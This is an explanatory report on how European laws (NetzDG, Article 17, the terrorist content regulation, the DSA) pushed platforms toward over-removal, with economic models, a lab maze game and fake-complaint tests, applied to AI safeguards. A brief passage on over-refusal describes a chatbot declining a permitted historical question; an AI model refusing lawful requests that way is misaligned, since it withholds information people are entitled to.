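# Legally mandated content filters in Europe and what they predict for laws requiring AI safeguards

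## The four European laws and the vocabulary of filtering errors

A mandated filter is an automated system that a law requires, or makes the only practical way to comply. Between 2017 and 2022, Germany and the European Union adopted four laws that made online platforms responsible for unlawful material their users post, and platforms have met those duties partly with filters. Governments are now placing comparable duties on companies that run AI systems. The European laws have operated long enough to provide evidence about what AI providers will block if a law makes them block certain outputs, how often they will block the wrong thing, and who will be able to tell. The European laws govern a different activity, however, because platform filters screen what one person publishes to many, while AI safeguards screen an exchange between one person and a machine.

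Some of the AI laws at issue list prohibited outputs, as China's rules for public chatbots do. Others address a single harm, such as sexual images of children or companion chatbots encouraging self-harm. Laws for the most capable models mostly require the developer to publish and follow a plan to guard against catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon. Providers' two main tools for complying are safety classifiers and refusals. A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt or an AI output for prohibited content and can stop the exchange. A refusal occurs when an AI system declines to answer, either because the developer trained it to or because a separate filter blocks the answer.

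### What the four laws require

Germany passed the first of the four laws, the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), known by its German abbreviation NetzDG. It took effect on 1 October 2017 and gave networks three months to set up the necessary procedures. It covered profit-making social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It defined unlawful content as content that amounted to one of about twenty criminal offences, including incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and the use of symbols of banned organisations.

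Once a network received a complaint, it had to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other unlawful content generally within seven days. It could take longer if the content's legality depended on facts, such as whether an allegation was false, or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body and accepted that body's ruling. It also had to explain its decision to both the complainant and the user who had posted the content.

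The act set a maximum fine of five million euros and invoked a general provision of German law that multiplies the maximum by ten for companies, which gives the 50 million euros reported by Commsrisk, a trade news site. Commsrisk notes that an early draft would have allowed a fine for a single wrong decision, but the final law covered only "systematic errors" in handling complaints. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group, reads the law the same way and reports that Facebook was fined for making its NetzDG complaint form too hard to find. Before the authorities could treat a post that a network had left up as unlawful, they needed a court ruling on that post. Deleting lawful content was not among the eight offences listed in the penalty section. Networks with more than 100 complaints a year had to publish half-yearly figures on complaints, deletions and response times, but not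 on mistaken deletions.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive works through liability for infringement. Under this article, which belongs to the part of the directive headed *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, a service that gives the public access to its users' uploads is itself communicating those works to the public, and so needs the rightholders' permission. Without permission it is liable unless it can demonstrate all of the following:

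- It made "best efforts" to obtain a licence.
- It made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep unavailable the specific works for which rightholders had supplied the necessary information.
- It removed works promptly on receiving a substantiated notice, and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

Services less than three years old with turnover below ten million euros have lighter duties. They must seek licences and act on notices, and must also prevent repeat uploads if they exceed five million monthly visitors. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the article into national law.

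Article 17 does not use the word "filter", and two of its paragraphs limit filtering. Cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not block uploads that do not infringe copyright, including quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and the article must not lead to a general monitoring obligation. Users must have a way to complain, and a human must review decisions to block. The directive does not define "best efforts" or specify how platforms should reconcile them with these requirements. The European Commission's guidance, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it, treats "best efforts" as a concept of EU law that should not vary with national law.

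Taylor Wessing's *The changing role of internet intermediaries*, an early law firm commentary, judged that platforms would probably need some filtering mechanism, at upload or promptly afterwards, for the works that rightholders had identified. *Understanding Article 17* (2024) states that filtering systems treat every upload as suspicious by default. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the duties to block works and prevent their return. *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2021), the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, considered the filtering of user uploads among other issues. The Court dismissed Poland's action in April 2022. Article 17 entitles rightholders to information on how the blocking works if they request it, but it does not require platforms to publish error figures.

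*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content online, has applied since 7 June 2022. Albus, in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, calls it the first EU instrument with binding rules on how hosting services moderate illegal content. An authority in any member state can send a service a removal order that gives the exact web address and the reasons, and the service must remove or block the item across the EU within one hour. If the authority has never sent that service an order, it must first give 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in an emergency. Because the authority has already judged the item, the service needs staff available at all hours more than it needs a filter.

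The pressure to automate comes from another part of the regulation. A national authority can find that a service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for instance because it received two or more final removal orders in the previous twelve months. The provider must then take "specific measures" of its choice against such content, such as more staff, technical means of detection or better tools for user reports. The regulation expressly rules out an obligation to use automated tools, and a provider that uses technical measures must add safeguards, in particular human oversight. But the authority can find the measures inadequate and require further ones.

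Systematic or persistent failure to obey removal orders carries a fine of up to 4% of global annual turnover. The definition of terrorist content excludes material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. The drafters evidently saw the risk of over-removal, because they wrote in the preamble that member states should ensure that penalties do not encourage the removal of material that is not terrorist content. Services that act against terrorist content must publish yearly reports that include the number of items they restored after complaints.

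The Digital Services Act (DSA) is much broader (Council of the European Union, 2022). It covers all kinds of illegal content, as well as the enforcement of platforms' own rules. It entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied generally since 17 February 2024, according to the German government's draft implementing law (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065*). It applied earlier to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, starting four months after the Commission notified them of their status.

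The DSA forbids any general obligation to monitor users' content or to look for signs of illegal activity. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it does know. A notice from a user counts as knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The provider must decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the DSA sets no fixed deadline. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. These include illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, so platforms must avoid removing too much as well as too little.

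The DSA stands out for its disclosure rules. All but small providers must report on their moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. A platform that restricts a user's content or account must give the user a statement of reasons that names the legal or contractual ground and indicates any use of automation. Users of all but the smallest platforms then have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *DSA News Hub* (2025).

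The DSA replaced most of NetzDG. Because the EU had set out to harmonise the field completely, Germany had to adapt or repeal its own rules on the same matters, as a Bundestag document on the change explains. It did so in a package that included the Bundestag's *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024) and took effect on 14 May 2024. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), the federal law gazette, repealed sections 2 to 3f and 5a of NetzDG, which removed the half-yearly reports, the complaint procedure and both deadlines. The remaining law mainly requires certain networks to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents, with a fine of up to 500,000 euros for failing to do so.

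In practice, the DSA replaced NetzDG before its formal repeal, on 17 February 2024 for most networks and in late August 2023 for the first very large platforms. German authorities could still finish fine proceedings they had opened under the old rules before those dates. Studies of NetzDG therefore describe a regime that ran from the start of 2018 to 2023 or early 2024.

The new German rules also changed what providers can be fined for. A provider now commits an offence if it repeatedly decides on notices arbitrarily or without objectivity, which could in principle cover wrongful deletion as well as wrongful inaction. The offence does not cover deciding slowly. While the new act was still in preparation, Bavaria's justice minister complained in a statement published by the Bayerische Staatsregierung that authorities would lose the legally secure fines available under NetzDG, which he called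 a clear step backwards.

### How strongly each law pushes towards automation

None of the four laws simply orders a filter, but complying without one would be harder under some than others. The table lists them from hardest to easiest. The ranking is a judgement based on the provisions, since nobody has measured this difficulty directly.

| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline | Maximum sanction | Push towards automation |
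|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | Information from a rightholder about a work | At upload or soon after | Copyright liability | Strong |
| Terrorist content regulation | A removal order, or a finding that the service is exposed | One hour for orders | 4% of global turnover | Fairly strong for exposed services, weak for others |
| NetzDG (until 2023–24) | A complaint | 24 hours, or generally seven days | 50 million euros | Moderate |
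| DSA | A notice or, for very large platforms, a risk assessment | "Timely" | 6% of global turnover | Weak for most services |

Article 17 comes first because the platform must keep a work out before anyone complains about a particular upload, and must prove that it tried. No staff could compare every new video with a catalogue of millions of songs and films. An exposed service under the terrorism regulation must also find the material itself, but it has a wider choice of means, and its duty starts only after an authority has found that it is exposed.

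Under NetzDG, by contrast, a person could in principle read every complaint, but the 24-hour limit still made some automated sorting attractive. As Commsrisk points out, a network had to look at each complaint within the first hours to learn whether it concerned "manifestly unlawful" content. The DSA comes last because it imposes no duty to search and no deadline, although its risk duties may push the largest platforms further than the table suggests.

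A filter on a platform regulated by one of these four laws is not necessarily there because of the law. Large platforms already ran filters before the laws existed, the best known being YouTube's copyright system, and they also filter for their own reasons, such as advertisers' preferences.

### Matching, classification and the error terms

Upload filters check user content before or at publication and can block it. They use two methods, matching and classification. Matching detects copies of known items. The platform computes a compact digital fingerprint for each item in a reference database, then compares the fingerprint of each new upload with those. Good fingerprints still match after cropping, compression or a change of pitch. Classification handles items that nobody has seen before. A model trained on examples labelled by people scores how likely each new item is to be prohibited.

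Matching and classification fail differently. A matching system can correctly detect thirty seconds of a film in a video and still block a lawful review, or a news report that shows part of a terrorist video, because whether the copy is lawful depends on its purpose. A classifier can make the same mistake, and it can also misclassify the content, for instance by scoring a sarcastic quotation of a threat as a threat. Matching suits Article 17 because rightholders supply the reference material. Insult and incitement, the main subjects of NetzDG complaints, mostly need classification or a human reader. So do AI outputs, because a model generates them anew each time, so the record of classifiers is a better guide to AI safeguards than the record of matching.

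An office spam filter can illustrate the error terms. Suppose it receives 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. It blocks 90 emails, of which 80 are spam and 10 are legitimate.

- The 10 blocked letters are **false positives**, permitted items that the filter stopped.
- The 20 spam messages that reached the inbox are **false negatives**, prohibited items that got through.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that deserved blocking: 80 out of 90, or 89%.
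- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are in fact prohibited: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The **threshold** is the score above which the filter blocks. If the office lowers it, the filter will catch more spam and stop more letters.

"Error rate" is ambiguous even in this small example. Of the emails the filter blocked, 11% were genuine, but it blocked only 1.1% of all genuine emails. Its accuracy, the share of all emails it handled correctly, was 97%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 90%. Precision also depends on the base rate. Where spam is rarer, genuine emails make up a larger share of what the same filter blocks. The DSA's reporting article requires indicators of accuracy and error but prescribes no formula, so two platforms can publish figures that look comparable but were calculated differently.

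### Three yardsticks for a wrong removal

All of these terms assume that someone knows which items are prohibited, and the research on platforms is less uniform on this point than it looks. If a platform whose rules ban all nudity deletes a lawful photograph of a woman breastfeeding, a lawyer who checks deleted posts against the criminal code will count the removal of a lawful post, while the platform's own quality team will count a correct decision. If the rules made an exception for breastfeeding and a classifier failed to apply it, the lawyer's count would stay the same, but the quality team would record an error.

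A deleted item raises three separate questions: whether the law allowed it, whether the platform's rules allowed it, and whether the platform removed it wrongly, meaning without a valid ground in either. The DSA applies the third test to complaints, requiring a platform to reverse a removal when the content is neither illegal nor contrary to its terms. Under the older laws, the test is legality alone. For Article 17 this means whether an upload infringes copyright, and for NetzDG it meant whether a post amounted to one of the listed offences. The terrorism regulation requires a service to reinstate content that it removed without justification, but still lets the service enforce its own terms.

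Over-removal means removing content that the law allows. Counting it is of little use in measuring a filter's mistakes unless we also know what the platform's rules allowed. A study could correctly find that nearly all the comments a platform deleted were lawful, and the platform could correctly report very few errors that same year, if most of those comments broke its own rules. Statements of reasons help somewhat because they separate legal grounds from contractual ones. But the platform chooses which ground to cite, and a platform that fears a legal penalty can write the law's prohibition into its own rules and cite those.

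The term "over-refusal" is similarly ambiguous for AI systems. It means refusing a request that the governing rule allows, but that rule may be a statute or the provider's usage policy. A chatbot that declines to explain how a historical nerve-agent attack worked may comply with its provider's policy and still withhold information that every relevant law permits.

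## Theory: why penalties push a provider towards removing too much

A provider can err by leaving unlawful content up or by taking lawful content down. The laws above threaten fines or damages for the first mistake, but most of them impose little penalty for the second. Lawyers and economists have long based predictions on this difference, and the core of their argument can be written in one line of algebra.

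### The removal threshold

Suppose the provider thinks an item is unlawful with probability p. Let L be the expected penalty for leaving an unlawful item up, and B the provider's loss from removing a lawful one, such as advertising revenue or a user's goodwill. Leaving the item up then costs p × L on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × B. A provider that minimises its own costs removes the item when

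p × L > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + L).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If L = 100 and B = 1, it is 1/101, so the provider removes any post it believes is more than about 1% likely to be unlawful, even one it believes is 98% likely to be lawful. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so a penalty of one euro has the same effect if a lost post costs the provider one cent. With no penalty, the threshold is 100%, and the law gives the provider no reason to remove anything.

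L is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so the maximum fine in a statute is a poor guide to L. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example from data-protection law, in which a company can save 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year by not complying but risks a penalty of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. If the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is 15%, non-compliance costs 52.5 crore on average, and complying is cheaper once that chance passes about 3%. With penalties this large, the incentive to comply depends on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

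Any threshold below 100% means removing some lawful content, but that alone does not make a law bad. If missing an unlawful item does a thousand times as much damage as wrongly removing a lawful one, the best threshold for society is about 0.1%, and a provider using 1% removes too little. A provider removes too much, from society's point of view, when the ratio of L to B is higher than the ratio of the harm of unlawful content to the value of lawful content.

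### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

In practice the provider often knows only whether a filter flagged a post, and how far a flag raises p depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are unlawful. If 1,000 of a million posts are unlawful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 950 posts rightly and 9,990 wrongly. Its precision, the share of blocked posts that are unlawful, is about 9%, even though it classifies 99% of all posts correctly. Most of the blocks are wrong because lawful posts outnumber unlawful ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate on lawful posts produces many wrongful blocks.

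If engineers cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks 999 posts and its precision rises to about 49%, so slightly more than half of its blocks are still mistakes.

Whether a provider would act on such a weak signal depends on L and B. With the first filter, blocking every flagged post costs 9,990 × B and leaving them all up costs 950 × L, so blocking is cheaper when L is more than about 10.5 times B. If L = 100 and B = 1, blocking is far cheaper.

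The provider could have people check the flagged posts before blocking them. But about 91% of those posts are lawful and each lawful post is worth 1 to the provider, so even a perfect check saves it only about 0.91 per flagged post compared with blocking everything. If the moderator's time costs more than that per post, the provider will block them all unchecked.

### Collateral censorship

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Such gatekeepers can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Gatekeeper liability works best where the gatekeeper can tell misconduct from ordinary business, which is often hard to do with speech.

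Balkin (2018) applies the idea to the internet in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*. Collateral censorship, a term the legal scholar Michael Meyerson coined in 1995, occurs when the state targets one party to control the speech of another. A newspaper has an interest in defending its reporters' work, but a platform has no such interest in defending a stranger's post. Turning away a few speakers hardly affects the platform's business, while repeated liability for strangers' speech might seriously damage it, so Balkin expects it to block too much. Delay also hurts the user, because a blocked post stays down until someone at the company decides to restore it. Balkin counts NetzDG among the laws that work this way, but he argues from incentives and does not measure what German networks deleted.

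Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that the distinctive harm of intermediary liability is the suppression of speech that its author, facing the same law, would have published. Liability makes authors cautious too, but if that were the whole problem, the remedy would be to change the underlying law, such as defamation law. Suppose an author values a post at 50 and the platform values it at 1, while both face a penalty of 100. The author publishes unless the post is more than 33% likely to be unlawful, whereas the platform removes it if that likelihood is above 1%. Collateral censorship is the platform's removal of posts that fall between those two thresholds.

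Wu expects a platform to benefit less from a post than its author does, and to face more legal risk. People write for reputation, revenge, a sense of duty or the pleasure of expressing themselves, and none of this benefits the platform. The platform earns advertising revenue, but that revenue hardly depends on any single post. Its legal risk is greater because it knows less about the facts than the author does and has less time to check them. Some of the most valuable speech is therefore the most exposed to removal. For example, a true report of corporate wrongdoing on a financial message board looks much like a libel.

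Wu also thinks immunity is the wrong response where the supposed intermediary is really the speaker, or where the duty could only sensibly apply to an intermediary, such as an internet provider's promise to scan email for viruses. NetzDG's duty to run a complaints procedure is arguably of the second kind, since it makes no sense to impose it on an author. This may weaken the case for giving platforms immunity from that duty, but they still have an incentive to remove too much, because B and L are the same whoever the legislator meant the duty for.

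### Economic models of liability

*An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) formalizes these arguments. In the model, a platform knows only the probability that each item is harmful. Hosting an item earns the platform some revenue and brings society a larger benefit, but a harmful item also does a fixed amount of damage to a third party. The platform chooses the probability of harm above which it removes items.

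Under full immunity, the platform may host too much or too little, because it ignores both the harm to third parties and part of the benefit to society. Under strict liability, where it pays for all the harm, it always removes too much if, as the model assumes, every item is worth more to society than to the platform. It stops hosting where expected damages equal its revenue, but the social optimum is to continue until expected harm equals the social benefit. The removal threshold in this model is revenue divided by harm, because the platform loses revenue on every item it removes, lawful or not. When L is a hundred times B, this threshold differs from B/(B + L) by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

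Grimmelmann and Zhang then let the platform pay to find out whether an item is harmful. Checking is worthwhile only in a middle range, where the answer is uncertain enough to change the decision. If a check costs 1 and an item is worth 10 to society but 2 to the platform, society would want checks on items up to 90% likely to be harmful, since 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The platform stops checking at 50%, since 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and removes anything more likely to be harmful without checking it. Even if checks were free and the platform could remove only harmful items, it would typically still remove some harmless ones that earn it nothing.

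Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, reject the inference that platforms should therefore have broad immunity. They argue that many victims are outside the platform's network, wrongdoers often cannot pay damages, platforms profit from the engagement that harmful content attracts, and automated monitoring has made prevention feasible. In an earlier model of online marketplaces by Xinyu Hua and Spier, as Grimmelmann and Zhang summarise it, immunity is best if harmful sellers can pay for the damage they do, but platform liability improves welfare if they cannot.

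Spier and Van Loo accept that excessive damages would make platforms overzealous. When content harms some people and benefits others, a platform liable for all the harm will block too much. They propose making it liable for the harm minus the benefits, so that it blocks the right amount. This answers the theoretical objection, but a court or regulator would have to put a value on the benefits of speech. None of the four European laws sets its sanction that way.

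*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that chooses how strict a copyright filter to build. A filter of strictness e blocks a share e of infringing uploads and a share γe of legitimate ones, so a stricter filter blocks more of both. The rightholder later detects a share η of the infringements that got through and sends a notice.

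Under the usual notice-and-takedown rule, the platform in this model complies with every notice, because processing one costs less than paying damages. Since it never pays damages, the threat of them does not lead it to build the right filter. De Chiara and colleagues conclude in their summary, *The Economics of Online Copyright*, that platforms may rely too much on notices and invest too little in effective filters. A platform can therefore filter too little at upload and still comply too readily with notices.

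The model also yields an ideal charge for each detected infringement. Let β be the share of uploads that are legitimate, H the harm from an undetected infringement, and W the combined benefit of a hosted item to viewers and its uploader. The charge is

(1 − η)H/η − W[γβ + (1 − β)(1 − η)] / [(1 − β)η].

With β = 0.9, η = 0.5, H = 100 and W = 20, the ideal charge is 44 if γ is 0.1. If γ is 0.2, so that the same strictness blocks twice as many legitimate uploads, the charge falls to 8. It can in principle be negative, which would mean paying the platform. A legislator who bases a penalty only on the rightholder's harm will therefore set it too high, and the error grows as the filter gets worse at recognising legitimate uploads. In the researchers' own simulation, the ideal charge raised total welfare by 38% over current policy. The rightholder gained, while the platform, its users and its uploaders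 lost.

Liability may also change which platforms exist. Beard, Ford and colleagues (2018) modelled the safe harbours that protect platforms from copyright claims and found that minimal liability favours infringing platforms over responsible ones. In their model, a greater risk of liability splits the market between a platform that offers only legitimate, high-value content and one that mixes infringing and low-value material. In such a market, a study of only the large platforms would miss part of the law's effect.

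### What would move the threshold

The claim that penalties cause over-removal depends on L being much larger than B. The table starts from L = 100 and B = 1 and changes one thing at a time. The numbers are invented to show the size of each effect.

| Change | B | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Fining only systemic failure cuts L to a tenth | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Users who leave over wrongful removals raise B to 5 | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
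| A regulator adds an expected penalty of 20 per wrongful removal | 21 | 100 | 17% |
| 1% of wrongly removed users win an appeal that costs the provider 100 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| The provider installs a better classifier | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |

Fining only systemic failure matters most for NetzDG, which did not punish single wrong decisions. L for one post was therefore the fine multiplied by how much missing that post raised the chance of being fined. Suppose a missed post raised the chance of a 50-million-euro fine by one in ten million. L would then be five euros, and if deleting a lawful post cost the network five cents, the threshold would still be about 1%. If the chance rose by only one in a billion, L would be five cents and the threshold 50%. Nobody has published the true figure, so theory alone cannot settle whether NetzDG should have caused much over-removal. L is also close to zero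 for a network that is clearly in compliance and much higher for one near the limit, so a network that doesn't know where the limit is has a reason to stay well away from it.

A short deadline leaves the threshold B/(B + L) unchanged but makes it harder for the provider to estimate p accurately. If the threshold is 1%, a reviewer who lacks the time to rule out illegality will remove the post. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes that very fast removal can limit the spread of content but may also lower precision. In the study's simulation, which used measured takedown delays, prompt removal markedly reduced the spread of illegal content.

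On the other side of the ratio, some commentators expect lost customers and bad publicity to restrain platforms. Wu doubts that these are enough, because users often lack a real alternative and cannot see what a platform has blocked. Business interests do seem to limit removal in at least one case. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask search engines to delist certain results about them. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, point out that Google disputes many of these requests, and suggest that it does so because a search engine with missing results is a worse product. They consider Google's record on copyright notices less favourable. B therefore depends on the service and the type of content. It may be different again for an AI provider, because the person it refuses is its own customer.

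B can also be negative. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) observes that users want to speak freely but abhor content they find offensive, so a platform can justify either strict or lax moderation, whichever is more profitable. If a lawful post drives away users or advertisers, the platform gains by deleting it, whatever the law requires.

A regulator can raise B directly by punishing wrongful removal. The threshold rises to 50% only if the expected penalty makes B as large as L, and the expected penalty for the German offence of repeatedly deciding notices arbitrarily is probably far too small for that. A platform can also avoid much of the pressure from such penalties by banning the content in its own terms.

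Paid appeals have the same effect through users. Fiala and Husovec propose an independent body to which a user can appeal for a fee, with the provider paying if it loses, and they tested the idea in a laboratory game. In the theory from their earlier working paper, *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process*, the only equilibrium without such a body is that providers remove too much and users do not complain. Users may think the post is not worth the trouble, assume that the provider knows the law better, or expect it to refuse. The appeals row in the table shows that even a charge equal to L barely moves the threshold if only one in a hundred users whose posts are wrongly removed appeals, but would raise it to about 50% if all of them did.

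A better classifier changes how many lawful items fall above the threshold without moving the threshold itself. It is the only item in the table that can reduce both false positives and false negatives. However, Fiala and Husovec argue that investment helps resolve cases where the odds are 80 to 20 either way, but that cases at 50 to 50 remain hard because the law itself is uncertain.

A more accurate filter can increase wrongful blocking where penalties are low. A provider with L equal to B would not act on either filter in the million-post example, because both have a precision below 50%. If the false-positive rate fell a little further, to 0.09%, precision would pass 51% and the provider would begin blocking posts automatically, about 900 of them lawful.

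### Predictions that data could refute

The theory makes several predictions about the effects of mandated filters. To test them, a study must hold the platform's own rules constant, because a platform can change those rules at the same time as a law takes effect.

- When a law raises L, the share of lawful items among removals should rise. If it stays flat while total removals grow, the platform was probably finding more unlawful content without lowering its threshold.
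- Over-removal should be worse where the provider is liable for each item, as under Article 17, than where only systemic failure brings a fine. Similar rates of wrongful removal under both, for comparable content, would count against the model.
- Wrongful removals should cluster in content that resembles something unlawful, such as parody, quotation and accusations of wrongdoing. If they are spread evenly over ordinary posts, technical faults or careless notices are a better explanation than fear of penalties.
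- For filters with similar error rates, precision should be lowest for the rarest violations. This follows from arithmetic, so a contrary finding would suggest that the filters' error rates differ after all or that the platform sends rare cases to people.
- Penalties for wrongful removal and paid appeals should make the provider's first decisions more accurate. If they only lead to more reinstatements afterwards, they have compensated some users without changing the threshold.
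- Under the same law, services that lose more from each wrongful removal should remove less lawful content. If a search engine and a social network respond identically to equally doubtful complaints, B matters less than the theory assumes.

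## Experiments: laboratory games and test complaints

Researchers can't count wrongful removals without knowing which items were lawful, and lawyers often disagree about real posts. Experiments can avoid this problem by using cases whose right answer is set in advance. In a laboratory, players can judge puzzles with known solutions, for rewards and penalties that resemble a platform's. In the field, a researcher can post a plainly lawful text and send the provider a false complaint about it.

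### The maze game

Fiala and Husovec ran their laboratory game with 148 social science students at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019. The instructions never mentioned platforms or content. One player in each pair stood in for the provider, saw a maze for 15 seconds and had to say whether it had a way through. About half the mazes did, and these represented unlawful content, so "yes" counted as removing an item and "no" as leaving it up. The other player stood in for the content creator and saw the same maze for 30 seconds, because people usually know their own posts better than a platform does. The time limit and the mix of easy and hard mazes created uncertainty about legality.

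Each player started a round with 10 tokens. A removal, right or wrong, cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing. Each unlawful item left up added ten percentage points to the provider's chance of losing everything earned in that set of five rounds. With about 50 tokens at stake, such a mistake cost the provider roughly 5 tokens on average. The creator could pay 2 tokens to protest, but the computer forwarded only a quarter of protests to the provider, chosen at random. Each forwarded protest cost the provider 1 token unless the provider reversed the decision.

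Under these payoffs, a provider who cannot tell whether a maze has a way through should always remove the item. The students removed items in only 65% of decisions over the last 15 rounds, but most of their mistakes were wrongful removals. They removed a lawful item in 30% of all decisions and left up an unlawful one in 12%. They removed about 57% of the lawful items. A hurried player who finds no way through a maze would more naturally answer "no", so the lean towards "yes" probably comes from the payoffs. The experiment cannot prove this, because no group played without the one-sided penalty.

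Mistakes also rose from 28% of decisions in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and a growing share of them were wrongful removals. Fiala and Husovec conclude that providers learn to err on the side of caution. Harder mazes may also explain some of the extra removals. In a separate online survey of 48 students, reported in the paper's appendix, a majority could solve seven of the mazes from the first half but only three from the second. Even so, a player who removes when in doubt is still behaving as the theory predicts.

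### What an outside dispute body changed

All the students played the first 15 rounds under these rules. In the last 15 rounds, the rules stayed the same for 72 of them, while the other 76 gained access to a dispute body. A creator whose protest had failed could take the case there for 5 tokens. If the creator won, the provider had to pay the creator 8 tokens and reverse the decision. The body was a computer program that always ruled correctly.

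| Last 15 rounds | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of lawful items | about 57% | about 37% |
| Unlawful items left up, as a share of all first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that creators protested against | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
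| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

The rise in correct final outcomes was statistically very clear (p < 0.0001), even though the students formed only 35 independent groups. It came mainly from the body overturning decisions. Creators went to the body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. Providers who received a protest also gave way more often with the body (17 of 30 cases) than without it (1 of 7), but these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

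The providers' first decisions became less biased toward removal but not clearly more accurate. Removals fell from 65% of decisions to 48%, so the providers had evidently raised their threshold for removing items. But as wrongful removals fell, the number of unlawful items left up rose, and the drop in total first-round errors, from 42% to 37%, could be chance (p = 0.15). Accuracy improved from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but stayed at about 55% on hard ones. Having to pay for mistakes made the providers try harder where effort could help, but they could not read a hard maze in 15 seconds, whatever the penalty.

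A provider that lost a dispute paid 8 tokens, more than the roughly 5 it risked by leaving an unlawful item up. Fiala and Husovec warn that an even higher charge could lead providers to leave too much up, and they recommend setting the amount carefully.

The 17-point gain in final outcomes compares two groups at the same stage of the game. Within the group that received the dispute body, correct outcomes rose only from 70% to 75% after the body was introduced, a change that is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Fiala and Husovec attribute the smaller gain to the general rise in mistakes over the session. The comparison between groups is better because it removes that trend, but the smaller gain is a reason not to treat 17 points as a firm estimate.

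A real dispute body would probably achieve less, mainly because fewer people would use it. The students protested against 44% of removals, whereas users of real platforms often contest fewer than 1%, according to the research that Fiala and Husovec review. Without the dispute body, the students also protested less as they gained experience, with the rate falling from 20% of removals in the first half to 12% in the second. If users give up in the same way when complaints rarely succeed, a low complaint rate is a poor measure of how many removals were right.

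Several features of the game also limit what it can predict about a particular law. Half of the items were unlawful, a far higher share than on any large platform, and the provider earned nothing extra by hosting a lawful one. The game penalized individual mistakes, which is closer to liability under Article 17 than to NetzDG's fines for systematic failure. The players were students risking a few euros, and they may decide differently from a company with lawyers and customers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a charge for wrongful removal can shift decisions, but weak evidence of how much a given charge would shift them at a real platform.

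### Mill and Multatuli

Test complaints study real companies instead of students. In 2003, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung ran what they called a "mystery shopper" test, described in *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004). They posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with one major internet provider in Britain and one in the United States. They then complained of copyright infringement in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation.

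The British provider removed the page almost immediately, without investigating. The American one asked for more details and for the formal declarations that US copyright law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. The researchers left the American test unfinished after two exchanges because, as Ahlert (2004) explained in the mailing-list message *more on copyright takedown experiment*, continuing would have meant lying in that declaration.

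Ahlert and his colleagues blamed the British provider's haste on the lack of a standard European procedure. They tested only one provider on each side of the Atlantic, so they could not rule out that the two companies just had different habits. Ahlert also thought the American provider had followed its procedure without looking at the page. If so, the perjury rule protected Mill's text by deterring the false complainant, and the American provider was no more careful than the British one.

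*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a larger repeat of the test by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The group posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli with ten providers. The page gave the date in its first line and stated at the end that the work was in the public domain. The group then wrote to the providers from a Hotmail address, posing as a lawyer for a fictitious "E.D. Dekkers society". The supposed lawyer claimed that the society owned the copyright and warned that European law made the provider liable if it did not act at once.

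Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One did so within three hours and told its customer that the infringement was a fact. Another sent the complainant the customer's address, year of birth, telephone number and private email address without being asked, and took the page down after he threatened legal action. Two sent questionnaires asking for proof, then accepted answers that gave a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and added no new argument.

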